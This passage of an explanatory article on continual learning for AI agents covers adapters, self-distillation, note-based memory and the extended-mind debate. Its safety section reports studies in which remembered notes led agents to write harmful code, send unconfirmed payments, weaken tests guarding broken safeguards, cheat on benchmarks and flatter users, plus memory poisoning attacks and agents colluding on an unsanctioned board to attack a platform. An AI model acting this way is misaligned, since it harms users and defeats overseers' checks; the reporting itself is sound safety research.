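Catastrophic forgetting is the best-documented obstacle. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on three skills in turn: science questions, tool calls and medical reasoning. With ordinary fine-tuning, the score on each skill dropped once training moved on to the next. Fine-tuning can also damage the skill it is supposed to teach. When the team trained a reasoning model on medical questions that came with only short answers, the model's accuracy on such questions fell from 31.2% to 23.5%. It had learned to answer briefly, and its average output shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. Fine-tuning a coding agent on a log of finished repairs, without the reasoning behind them, could have the same effect.

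A single session also provides few examples, and often doesn't show whether the work succeeded. A user may close the window because the fix worked or because they gave up. If the model grades its own work instead, its grading errors end up in the training data. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which is about small models that learn from users' feedback, lists the known problems: models have trouble correcting their own reasoning without outside feedback, models acting as judges have systematic biases, and training on a model's own outputs can degrade it over generations. Shenfeld and colleagues used expert demonstrations and left noisy demonstrations, including user conversations, to future work.

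At two bytes per weight, a full copy of a model with 27 billion weights is 54 GB, so storing a separate copy for each of a million users would take 54,000 TB. Adapters are far smaller. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) reports about 85 MB per adapter for a model of that size, and 1.5 minutes of training on one H200 graphics processor. A million adapters would therefore take 85 TB of storage and 25,000 processor-hours per round of training. These figures leave out serving. A vendor's server normally runs many users' requests through one set of weights, and with personal adapters it would also have to hold thousands of them in fast memory or keep swapping them in.

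Privacy is a reason not to train one shared model on everybody's sessions, because it might reproduce one customer's code or passwords in another customer's answers. Personal adapters avoid that but give up the benefit of pooling experience. In Continual-ARC, pooling made the trained model better at unfamiliar puzzles, but the puzzles contained nothing private, so the experiment couldn't test for leaks. A vendor can also erase a note or a personal adapter, but it can't easily remove one person's contribution from weights trained on thousands of people's sessions.

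Finally, a vendor tests a model before releasing it, and the results apply only to the weights it tested. If a million users each had a personal adapter that was updated daily, the vendor would have to run the tests a million times a day or let people use untested models. After training, Shenfeld and colleagues retested their models on six benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction-following and coding, but none of these checks whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

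### A small adapter for each mistake

The weights of a language model are arranged in matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + BA

If the weight matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, the adapter they form contains 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. Training changes only the adapter, so removing it restores the original model exactly.

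Kansal and colleagues, from Princeton and Meta, use LoRA in a system called Self-Direction:

1. The agent attempts a task with the original model and fails. A grader, the user or the agent itself has to notice the failure.
2. The agent reviews the record of the attempt and writes up to 24 short examples of what it should have done.
3. The system trains a new adapter on these examples. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins.
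4. The agent tries again with the adapter. If that fails too, it makes a last attempt without it.
5. The system stores the adapter with a description of the task. When the agent later fails at something similar, the system can load the stored adapter instead of training a new one.

On GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches and other tools, Self-Direction raised the success rate of Qwen3.6-27B from 38.8% to 55.8%. Much of that gain comes from extra attempts, since giving the original model three attempts added 10.9 points. But Self-Direction averaged only 2.1 attempts per task, and the original model needed six to do as well. Putting the agent's reflections into the weights also scored 10.3 points higher than putting them into the context.

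The results were more modest when the researchers tested whether the lessons last. They had the agent repeat 185 tasks it had failed on three benchmarks, three times each. It succeeded all three times on 18.9% of them with Self-Direction and on 9.7% by retrying alone, so more than four fifths of the failures still had no reliable fix. Some of the learning transferred to new tasks. With adapters trained on GAIA's easiest level, the agent solved 51.2% of 86 harder questions, compared with 43% for the original model given two attempts.

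One adapter trained on all the lessons did worse than a separate adapter for each task, and loading the wrong adapter did worse than loading none. Self-Direction therefore has to search for the right lesson by comparing task descriptions, much as a harness searches for the right note. Moving lessons into weights this way saves room in the context window, but the system can still retrieve the wrong lesson.

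### Training a model to work without its notes

Context distillation trains a model to respond without a certain text as it would with that text in front of it. Let x be a task and c the helpful text, for example a note. The model with the note, p(y | x, c), acts as the teacher, and the same model without the note, p(y | x), is the student. The version by Shenfeld and colleagues, called on-policy self-distillation, works like this:

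1. The student produces an answer to x without seeing c.
2. The teacher reads c and computes, for each position in the student's answer, how likely it would have made each possible token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. After many rounds on many tasks, the model no longer needs c.

The gap that training has to close is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(y | x) × ln[p(y | x) / p(y | x, c)]

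The sum runs over all possible answers y. Take the note about running the build before the tests, with invented probabilities. Without the note, the model starts with the tests 90% of the time and with the build 10% of the time. With the note, it's 5% and 95%. Then D = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.05) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.95), or about 2.4. When the model behaves the same with and without the note, D is 0. (In practice, the researchers got the best results from a variant with the two distributions swapped.)

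Because the student model trains on its own answers, training changes its existing abilities less. Shenfeld and colleagues compared this method with others for teaching a model about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended, using about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles. The test included indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid in 2025.

| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions correct |
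|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% |
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Original model with the right article in its context | 91% | 100% |

The last row shows the best result possible with notes, because the model always received the right article. Training nearly matched that result, so whether training is worthwhile for plain facts depends on how often a search would fail.

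The method also reduced forgetting. The model learned the three skills in turn and kept them, though the researchers report some remaining loss of earlier abilities. Training took about 2.5 times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. The method also requires a model that uses its context well. On science questions, a model with 3 billion weights did worse with this method than with ordinary fine-tuning, while one with 14 billion did seven points better.

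Later work is more cautious. *iSDFT* (2026) describes the method as the choice with the most plasticity, because it treats the teacher's behaviour as the complete solution and not just as a direction for improvement. Lenton and colleagues tried self-distillation on Continual-ARC without success. The training that worked there used a stronger model as the teacher.

### Training data that the model writes itself

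SEAL, a system that Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) describe in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, has the model prepare its own study material:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", typically a list of things that follow from the passage.
2. The system trains an adapter on the self-edit.
3. The adapted model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The system compares several self-edits and trains the model to write more like the one that helped most.

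With this practice, the model answered 47.0% of the questions correctly, up from 33.5% after training on the passages alone. Its own material worked better than material from GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

The last two steps of SEAL need questions with known answers, which coding sessions rarely supply. SEAL also has to train and test a separate copy of the model for every candidate self-edit, and later self-edits can overwrite earlier ones. *STABLE* (2025) adds a check that accepts, scales down or rejects each edit according to how much it would make the model forget, similar to the tests Kang and colleagues use for harness changes.

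### Training that lasts for one task

Test-time training changes the weights only temporarily. For a grid puzzle, the system rotates and flips the worked examples to make more, trains an adapter on the enlarged set, answers the puzzle, and then discards the adapter.

Zweiger and colleagues tried this with a one-billion-weight model on eight puzzles, selected because the model could solve them when trained with suitable settings. It solved none when given the examples in its context. With temporary training, 20% of its attempts succeeded. This rose to 72.5% after the model had learned through SEAL to choose the training settings. Because the puzzles were selected this way, the results show that brief training can help a small model, but not how often it would help on puzzles in general.

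A newer version applies the idea to long texts by training the model on the text as it reads, so it doesn't have to look back over every earlier token. NVIDIA reports that a model with 3 billion weights ran 2.7 times faster with this method on 128,000 tokens of context, and 35 times faster on 2 million. This could make long sessions cheaper to run. But if the system discards the temporary weights when the session ends, the next session starts without them, so the agent still needs a note or some other record.

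### A "sleep" phase

On 27 October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented a design for models that alternate between taking in new information and processing it offline. Anthropic's "dreaming" rewrites notes, whereas Google's version changes weights. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, divide the offline phase into two stages:

1. **Consolidation.** Some parts of the model update often and others rarely. Before a fast part updates and loses what it holds, the system activates a small set of new weights in a slower part. It trains only these, until the enlarged model responds as the old one did.
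2. **Dreaming.** The model writes practice examples based on recent material. The system keeps the most promising ones and some random ones, trains a temporary copy of the model on each, and rewards the model for examples that improved the copy. This stage builds on SEAL.

Consolidation raised the average score of Qwen3-8B on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 73.8% to 79.2%. A simpler method, on-policy self-distillation, achieved about half of that gain, reaching 76.6%. In a test of learning facts from 200 passages, the full system answered 46.2% of questions correctly, compared with 43.2% for SEAL. Without dreaming, the full system's score fell to 36.2%.

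In another experiment, models learned two unfamiliar languages, one after the other. A model that relied on its context lost most of what it had learned, while one with three consolidation stages translated almost as well as when it had learned a single language. These results on forgetting are encouraging, but the experiments used benchmarks and mostly small models. They don't show what would happen after months of one person's contradictory requests and half-finished projects.

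### Learning between releases

Weights do change when a vendor trains and releases a new model, and sessions with an agent can be part of that training. Jung and colleagues at Apple describe a system for training on such sessions. It runs an ordinary harness, records every token the model produces along with its probability, and passes the recordings and the grades for each task to a training program. After training on software tasks, the small model Qwen3.5-4B solved 16.7 percentage points more of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software repairs, than before, and read about 15% as many lines of files. It had become better at finding its way around a project through training, without any notes.

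The researchers had set up those sessions themselves. Whether a customer's sessions enter training depends on the vendor's policy and the type of account. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that people on its Free, Pro and Max plans could choose whether to let it train new models on their chats and coding sessions, including those in Claude Code. The change didn't apply to business plans or to developers using its API. OpenAI's policy at the time was to train on consumers' conversations unless they opted out, and on business data only if the customer opted in.

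Even a user who agrees to training on their sessions shouldn't expect the next model to know their project. Training on many people's sessions can make a model better at running tests in general, but the fact that one project needs a build before its tests would be a tiny part of the data. A vendor would also have reason to prevent the model from memorizing that fact, since doing so would be a privacy leak. The user still needs the line in CLAUDE.md.

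### Will notes be enough?

Some researchers expect knowledge to remain outside the weights. In *Updates*, Artzi (2026) describes models designed to keep knowledge in a separate database, which makes it easier to trace a statement to its source or remove it. Artzi also reports that the first version was brittle and scaled badly, so the approach is not yet a proven alternative.

Lilian Weng, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a July 2026 post that models may absorb many improvements to the harness, but that "the need to specify goals and context will not disappear" (quoted in NeuronFeed's *Lilian Weng maps harness engineering as path to AI self improvement*). When announcing the post, Weng wrote that it is hard to forecast how much self-improving AI will rely on harnesses.

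Others expect the harness to become a means of training the model. Lenton and colleagues conclude from Continual-ARC that future training could teach models to operate harnesses in unfamiliar fields. Jung and colleagues already count training as part of a continual-learning agent, alongside the harness and its memory. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changes the weights, the harness and the solutions to a task together. Kansal and colleagues suggest a compromise in which an agent stores its lessons as text until enough computing power is available to train on them.

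Longer contexts don't clearly favour either notes or weight updates. They leave more room for notes, but NVIDIA's method achieves them by training the model as it reads. The experiments so far suggest that the better approach depends on the type of knowledge. In the test with Wikipedia articles, a model given the right text did at least as well as one given further training, and a vendor can replace that text when the facts change. For unfamiliar puzzles, and for finding the right files in a large project, training gave improvements that notes have not yet matched.

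## Does memory in files change how safely a model behaves?

Freezing the weights has a safety benefit, because customers run the same weights that the vendor tested. Those weights hold the model's trained dispositions, such as refusing to write malicious software or asking before it deletes something important, and notes can't alter them. But a disposition is a tendency to respond to inputs in a certain way, and an agent's notes are part of its input. In the notation of the first section, training fixes p_θ(y | z) for every possible input z, but the vendor can test only a small selection of these inputs. An agent that has filled a folder with its own notes is therefore working from inputs that nobody has tested.

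### Less caution after more experience

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured the effect with a coding agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked on the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and condensed its experience into written strategies. The researchers then sent it requests from the safety test RedCode-Gen, which asked for harmful code. In a third condition, they added a warning that the memories were for reference only and that the agent had to decide independently.

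| | Without memory | With memory | With memory and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Attack succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

The strategies came from ordinary bug fixing. We can't tell from the comparison whether particular lessons made the agent more compliant or any long block of coding advice would have done the same.

Feedback can also lead an agent to a bad shortcut. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model a memory of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. Without the memory, none of the seven models they tested gave an unsafe response. With it, an average of 71.8% of responses were unsafe, and a warning reduced this only to 51.4%. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing.

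In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent running Qwen2.5-72B stayed about as safe as it was at the start until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) applied the 40-case design to eleven newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses with or without memory. The table shows the range of unsafe responses for the other ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

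| Scenario | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 40–80% | 70–100% |
| Customer service | 0–10% | 90–100% |
| Medicine | 0% | 50–100% |
| Finance | 0–10% | 0–60% |

Each scenario has only ten cases, so one response changes a figure by 10 points, but the increase in customer service is too large and consistent to be chance. A written warning again had uneven effects, lowering GPT-5.2's rate from 100% to zero in sales but leaving it at 100% in customer service.

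### Ordinary requests that become standing rules

In those 40 cases, the researchers supplied the memories. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), agents write their own notes during harmless work. The agent gets a small chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, and asks for confirmation. The user replies with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent finishes the chore and writes a note. In a new session, the harness loads the note and the agent gets a simulated task with serious consequences. This time, the agent can look up information that gives it a reason to ask before acting.

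After one such chore, Claude Sonnet 4.6 noted that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". The agent sent a payment run of about $1.2 million to an unverified account in all ten attempts with this note in its context, and never without it.

The table shows how often five models acted without asking, averaged over 200 scenarios. In the middle condition, the harness loaded the transcript of the chore instead of the note.

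| Model | No memory | Transcript | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33.4% | 80.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17.0% | 53.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% |

The models still had the cautious disposition in their weights, since they nearly always asked when they had no memory of the chore. Sonnet 4.6 did badly on this test even though its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, had resisted the customer-service memories, so resistance in one test may not predict much about another.

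Liang and colleagues distinguish two causes. Let sc(H) be the situations in which the user's instruction really applies, given the history H, and sc(m) the situations that the wording of the memory m covers. When the agent wrongly acts on the memory in a situation x outside sc(H), there are two possibilities:

- If x is in sc(m), the agent followed a note that was too broad.
- If x is not in sc(m), the agent stretched the memory beyond its wording.

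Suppose acting without asking is right only in the original context, c₀, such as cleaning up scratch files. If a note states that condition, an agent that follows the note exactly does no harm. If the note leaves the condition out, the same agent acts without asking everywhere, and its rate of harmful actions rises from 0 to P(x ≠ c₀), the chance that a task comes from another context. A transcript records the original context, so the harm in the transcript column must come from the second cause.

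A correct procedure can have the same effect as a permission. In another experiment, agents spent ten sessions repairing outdated tests for correct code. They then faced 50 cases in which the test was right and the code was a broken safeguard, such as a check on who may delete data. In 5% of runs without memory and 41.2% of runs with its notes, Opus 4.8 altered the test so that it no longer detected the fault. For Sonnet 5, the share rose from 3.2% to 82.3%. This kind of harness-level forgetting is easy to overlook because a developer who counts passing tests would see an improvement.

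More capable models weren't reliably less affected by the notes. On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests an agent can pass only by violating the specification, notes from the same repairs raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%. They raised the rate for the weaker Sonnet 4.6 by only 4 percentage points, and for Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, from 18% to 19%.

Notes also affected how honestly the agents judged a user's work. After users had asked for kindness about a painful event, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem to a better one in 55% of comparisons, up from 21%. After users had complained about feedback that let errors through, Opus 4.7 reported nonexistent flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

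Liang and colleagues chose tasks to which the earlier instruction didn't apply, so these rates don't show how often such failures happen in everyday use. The harness also loaded the memory automatically, whereas a working agent may have to select from many notes and sometimes won't find the harmful one.

### Reading, correcting and deleting notes

When a note causes trouble, a person can delete it, and the next session starts without it. A single bad lesson in the model's weights can't be deleted this way.

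In Claude Code, the `/memory` command opens the notes and instruction files. `/doctor prompt-audit` has the model look for instructions that contradict each other or refer to missing files. The model proposes edits but changes nothing until the user agrees. According to Anthropic, a hook can also log which instruction files the harness loads, and when and why.

A project's CLAUDE.md is usually under version control, so a team can see who added a line, review it and restore an earlier version. Auto memory is in a folder outside the project, so the project's history doesn't record changes to it. Deleting an auto memory note doesn't delete the transcript it came from, so a later consolidation could write the note again.

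Agents can make some of the corrections themselves. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave agents a mix of sound and misleading memories and added each answer to the collection over three rounds. The table shows the share of unsafe results for Qwen3-235B in the third round.

| Protection | Questions | Tasks with tools |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9% | 83.1% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 45.4% | 84.3% |
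| Safety instructions and a tool for correcting memories | 16.7% | 70.0% |

When models answered questions, correcting the memories helped much more than safety instructions alone. In tasks with tools, the misleading memories were records of work that had apparently gone well, and most of the risk remained even with the correction tool.

A note's effect can be hard to judge from reading it. Liang and colleagues had a model rate how broad each note about confirmation was. Notes rated as fairly narrow led to unsafe actions in 79.1% of runs, compared with 86.0% for the broadest. A reviewer who removed only the broadest notes would therefore have missed much of the danger.

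Nor do the notes in the context reveal which of them caused an action. *DriftGuard* (2026) gives the example of an airline-booking agent that retrieves five memories, leaks the user's login details and reports a successful booking. Only neutralizing the third memory prevents the leak. A suspicious-looking note may be irrelevant, so finding the cause requires an experiment that changes one note and keeps everything else the same. For note i, the quantity to measure is

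effect of note i = P(unsafe action | all notes) − P(unsafe action | all notes except i)

Estimating each probability takes repeated runs. With 50 notes and 20 runs per condition, explaining one action would take 1,020 runs. Even then, two notes with the same bad advice could both appear harmless, because removing either one leaves the other in place.

People are also less likely to review memory files when there are many of them. A user can check a dozen notes in a few minutes, but few would read all 413 files that Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote while playing *Pokémon Red*.

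### False and hostile notes

A hostile instruction on a web page or in a document normally loses its effect when the session ends. If the agent saves it as a note, it can influence later sessions even after the original source is gone. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that remembers a false rule from an imported document, which could lead it to name the wrong company as the recipient of a payment in weeks of routine expense summaries. When agents running GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash had kept such a rule from outside content, they followed it in 59% to 76% of later tasks. They often completed the rest of the task normally, so the user had little reason for suspicion. These rates overstate the risk from a single hostile page, because they exclude cases in which the agent didn't keep the rule and because the tests encouraged the agent to adopt new working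 conventions.

The problem has also occurred in a real product, Claude Code. Researchers at Cisco, a networking and security company, found a way to plant false guidance in its memory that persisted across projects and restarts, and Anthropic changed the product in response. OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of security risks, now includes memory poisoning among its top ten risks for agents, according to its *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*.

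Documented safeguards against this include a Codex option to keep conversations that used outside sources out of memory, and a Claude Code prompt that asks the user to approve outside imports. Claude Code also asks for approval of rule files that are links to files elsewhere, and it doesn't follow such links to network locations. These measures control what enters memory, but a user can approve a file without reading it.

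Hooks, permission rules and a company's centrally managed settings still apply even when a bad note is in the context. A rule can stop an agent from reading a password file, but it can't easily detect that a false note has made the agent's advice worse.

### Memory that several people or agents share

Shared notes let an agent use one person's experience to help another, but they can also carry private information between users, as shared weights can. In the multi-user version of Continual-ARC, Lenton and colleagues had all users share one stored state, which would be risky with real customers. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) lists leakage from memory among the main risks of persistent agents and recommends storing as little as possible, in a form that people can review and revoke.

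Keeping notes in separate folders with separate access rights protects them better than telling the model to keep them confidential, because the model can't repeat a note that never enters its context. Claude Code's auto memory works roughly this way by default, since it stays on one machine. A team that moves such notes into a shared file loses this protection.

Sharing a memory file can also extend one person's permission to everyone who uses it. If a developer tells the agent to stop asking for confirmation and that instruction is saved in a shared file, the agent may stop asking the developer's colleagues too. Liang and colleagues suggest that notes record who gave a permission and for what task, and that the harness ask the user before the agent takes an irreversible action based on a remembered preference. They haven't tested whether this works.

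A false note can spread by the same route. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler, a security researcher at Cisco, argues that companies should control access to agents' memories as carefully as they control passwords and user accounts.

Agents can also create a shared record that nobody intended them to have. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. There was so much written evidence that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

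## Does a frozen model with written notes count as general intelligence?

The answer depends partly on whether we judge the model alone or the whole agent, including its harness and files. This choice also affects the more basic question of whether an agent that keeps notes is learning at all.

### Is note-taking a form of learning?

Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook *Machine Learning* gives the best-known behavioural definition of learning. A program learns from experience E, with respect to a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance on T, as measured by P, improves with E. The definition doesn't depend on what changes inside the program. Let E be Monday's session, T the repairs in that project, and P the number of steps a repair takes. By this definition, an agent that needs fewer steps on Tuesday because of its note about the build has learned.

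Mitchell accepted that the definition covers things few people would call learning. A database qualifies if users can update its entries, because it gives better answers after an update. Mitchell didn't try to capture the everyday meaning of "learning".

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, had proposed a different definition in 1983. For Simon, learning is a change in the system that lets it do the same task, or a similar one, better the next time. This adds the requirement that the learner itself must change, so we have to decide what the learner is. If M₁ stands for the agent's files before Monday's session and M₂ for the files after it, the session has this effect:

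(θ, M₁) → (θ, M₂)

When an agent updates its notes, the model θ stays the same, so the model has not learned. The agent consists of both the model and the notes, so it has learned if the update helps.

Writing notes doesn't always help. Gloaguen and colleagues found no measurable improvement from instruction files that agents generated with commands such as `/init`, so writing those files wasn't learning under either definition. The choice of T also matters, because an agent in Continual-ARC could learn to solve 25 kinds of puzzle without getting better at new kinds.

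An agent that runs the build first because of its notes avoids a failed test, and this benefit is real even though some people call note-taking a simulation of learning. The description is more useful as a warning about the model, since a user who sees only the conversation might think the model has changed between sessions when it hasn't.

### Otto's notebook

Philosophers disagree about whether something outside a person's head can be part of that person's memory. Andy Clark and David Chalmers started the modern debate in 1998 with the essay *The Extended Mind*. Under their parity principle, a process outside the head counts as cognitive if we would readily call it cognitive were it inside the head.

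Their main example compares two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street too. Clark and Chalmers say that both people already believed the museum was on 53rd Street before Inga recalled it and Otto opened the notebook.

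One objection is that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that we could equally say Inga believed only that the address was in her memory. They argue that adding a belief about where the address is stored explains nothing in either case, because Otto uses his notebook as routinely as Inga uses her memory, without thinking about it.

They don't count every written record as memory. An encyclopedia that someone rarely opens isn't part of that person's mind. Otto's notebook meets four conditions:

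1. Otto uses it constantly, and rarely acts without it when it contains something relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He trusts it automatically when he reads it.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers aren't sure about the fourth condition, since people may acquire beliefs without ever consciously accepting them, for example through subliminal perception.

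### Objections and replies

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa have been the most persistent critics, in the 2001 article *The Bounds of Cognition* and a later book of the same name. They accept that a mind could in principle extend beyond the head, but deny that Otto's does. Their best-known objection is that a close causal connection doesn't make one thing part of another. For example, the metal strip in a thermostat expands when the room gets warmer, but the expansion doesn't extend into the room.

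They also ask what makes a process cognitive. Part of their answer is that thoughts have meaning in themselves, while the words in a notebook have meaning only because people agree on how to use them. They point out that human memory has distinctive patterns that a notebook lacks, such as better recall for the first and last items in a list.

Clark replied that the question is whether the notebook belongs to a larger system that thinks. Nobody claims the notebook itself thinks, and a single neuron doesn't think either. Clark notes that a person may solve a logic problem by imagining overlapping circles, which is surely part of thinking even though the circles mean something only by convention. Clark also argues that an alien whose memory lacked human patterns of recall would still remember things.

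Robert Rupert made a related objection in 2004. When people learn a new association for an old cue, such as a friend's new phone number, the old one interferes, and Rupert saw no reason to expect this with a notebook. His objection is weaker for notes in a context window, because outdated answers interfered with current ones in tests by Poikarayil and colleagues.

### The four conditions applied to Claude Code

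Clark and Chalmers wrote about a person with a notebook. Clark's 2025 article *Extending Minds with Generative AI* also treats AI as an extension of human minds, not as something with an extended mind of its own. None of these works applies the four conditions to Claude Code. Doing so gives a mixed result.

| Condition | Claude Code's files |
|---|---|
| Constant use | The harness loads the main CLAUDE.md and the memory index in every session, but the model may never open the detailed notes |
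| Easy access | The index is already in the model's input; a detailed note takes a tool call, and index lines past the cut-off don't load |
| Automatic trust | Agents usually follow their files, even outdated ones |
| Past acceptance | Auto memory qualifies, at least loosely, because the agent wrote it; a CLAUDE.md written by other people doesn't |

The fourth condition matters in a case from the first section, where Tuesday's session would have gone just as well if a colleague had written the note. Without the condition, the agent would remember the build step whoever wrote the note, but with it, an agent that reads a colleague's note has only been told about the step. The condition also excludes a false rule that an attacker has planted, which can easily meet the other three conditions.

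The comparison with Otto is imperfect, though, because Otto would still be Otto if he lost his notebook. A coding agent keeps nothing from Monday's session on Tuesday except the files on disk, and the same weights serve many other users' agents at the same time. If anything here has a memory, it is the model together with one particular folder.

Adams and Aizawa distinguish a person's thoughts from a notebook because the thoughts have meaning in themselves. It is disputed whether anything in a language model's weights has meaning in that way. If nothing does, their criterion excludes the weights as well as the notes and gives no reason to distinguish them.

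### Is it like amnesia?

Anthropic's comparison with the film *Memento* suggests the model is like a person who can't form new memories. The best-studied real person with this condition is Henry Molaison, long known as H.M. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of his brain to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he could hold a conversation but soon forgot it. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He made fewer mistakes over three days, although each day he didn't remember having done the task before.

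Molaison gained a skill from practice without any record he could consult. A coding agent with a frozen model can keep facts and procedures as text for months, but practice alone doesn't improve the model. However, the model can read a whole folder of notes in seconds, much faster than Molaison could.

Molaison had amnesia after his operation, but he scored 112 on an intelligence test, above the average of 100. Most people would say he was still generally intelligent, so a lack of long-term memory can't by itself rule out general intelligence in the everyday sense. But he could not have done a job that depended on remembering last week's decisions. Whether that limitation counts against general intelligence depends on what the definition is for.

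### Intelligence as efficiency

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in the 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill alone is the wrong thing to measure. A developer can give a program almost any skill by building in enough knowledge or training it on enough examples. Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, over a range of tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes

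GD / (P + E)

GD is the generalization difficulty, or how far the task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. P is the relevant knowledge built into the system, and E is the relevant experience it gains. The full measure averages this over many tasks and gives more weight to valuable skills.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with GD = 0.6. The first has P = 0.1 and E = 0.2, so it scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second needs less experience (E = 0.1), but its designers built in much more knowledge (P = 0.5), so it scores 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 1. The first system is more intelligent by this measure, although it needed more experience.

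The formula does not restrict where a system stores what it learns, so frozen weights do not disqualify it. Notes from the agent's own sessions count as the product of experience, and advice that a person writes into the harness counts as built-in knowledge.

The ARC-AGI benchmarks come from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop. By its definition, a system has artificial general intelligence, or AGI, if it can learn every skill that people can learn, and with equal efficiency. ARC-AGI-3, its set of games without instructions, measures one form of efficiency, the number of actions an agent takes. If a typical successful human needs h actions to clear a level and the agent needs a, the level's score is

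S = min((h / a)², 1.15)

An agent that takes 25 actions where a human takes 20 scores (20/25)², or 64%. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, so a low score doesn't always mean the agent failed to finish. Later levels also count for more. In a game with six levels, an agent that clears the first three at human efficiency and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / (1 + 2 + … + 6), or 29%.

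OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, so a score of 100% is above the human average.

The score measures learning within one game, since agents carry nothing they learn from one game to the next. Lenton and colleagues designed Continual-ARC partly because Chollet's tests don't show whether an agent still has a skill weeks later.

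### Scores with and without files

The best results with files come from systems based on PRO-LONG, a harness that logs every action and its result. The agent searches this log by writing code. The table lists such results beside the scores ARC Prize measured under its own rules.

| Model | Official score, unpublished games | Score in another harness, public games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | 46.82% |
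| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | 41.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | 97.4% |

The official scores are from ARC Prize's list of results and its article *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In the last column, the scores for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 are from *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and the two for Opus are from Wu and colleagues.

The columns differ in more than the harness. The last column uses 25 public games, so a designer can adjust a harness until it does well on those games. Fable 5's 97.4% takes the better of two runs on each game. Opus 5's 99.95% comes from a run that cleared all 183 levels, the highest-scoring of three runs with different settings. The other two scored 96.87% and 98.33%, so the high score wasn't a fluke. We can't compare the Opus 5 and Fable 5 scores directly because the action limits and scoring modes were different.

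Selection can raise a score in other ways. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports that the harness Schema reached about 99% on the public games. Schema first ran the games with Claude Opus 4.8, then used Fable 5 to repeat every game that scored below 80 and kept the higher score.

To find out what the log contributes, Fox and colleagues ran the same coding agents without it, but still let them write notes and save files. Adding the log, a complete record that the agent could search, raised the score in these games by 15.7 to 21.0 percentage points, depending on the model, while extra tools for writing notes added little.

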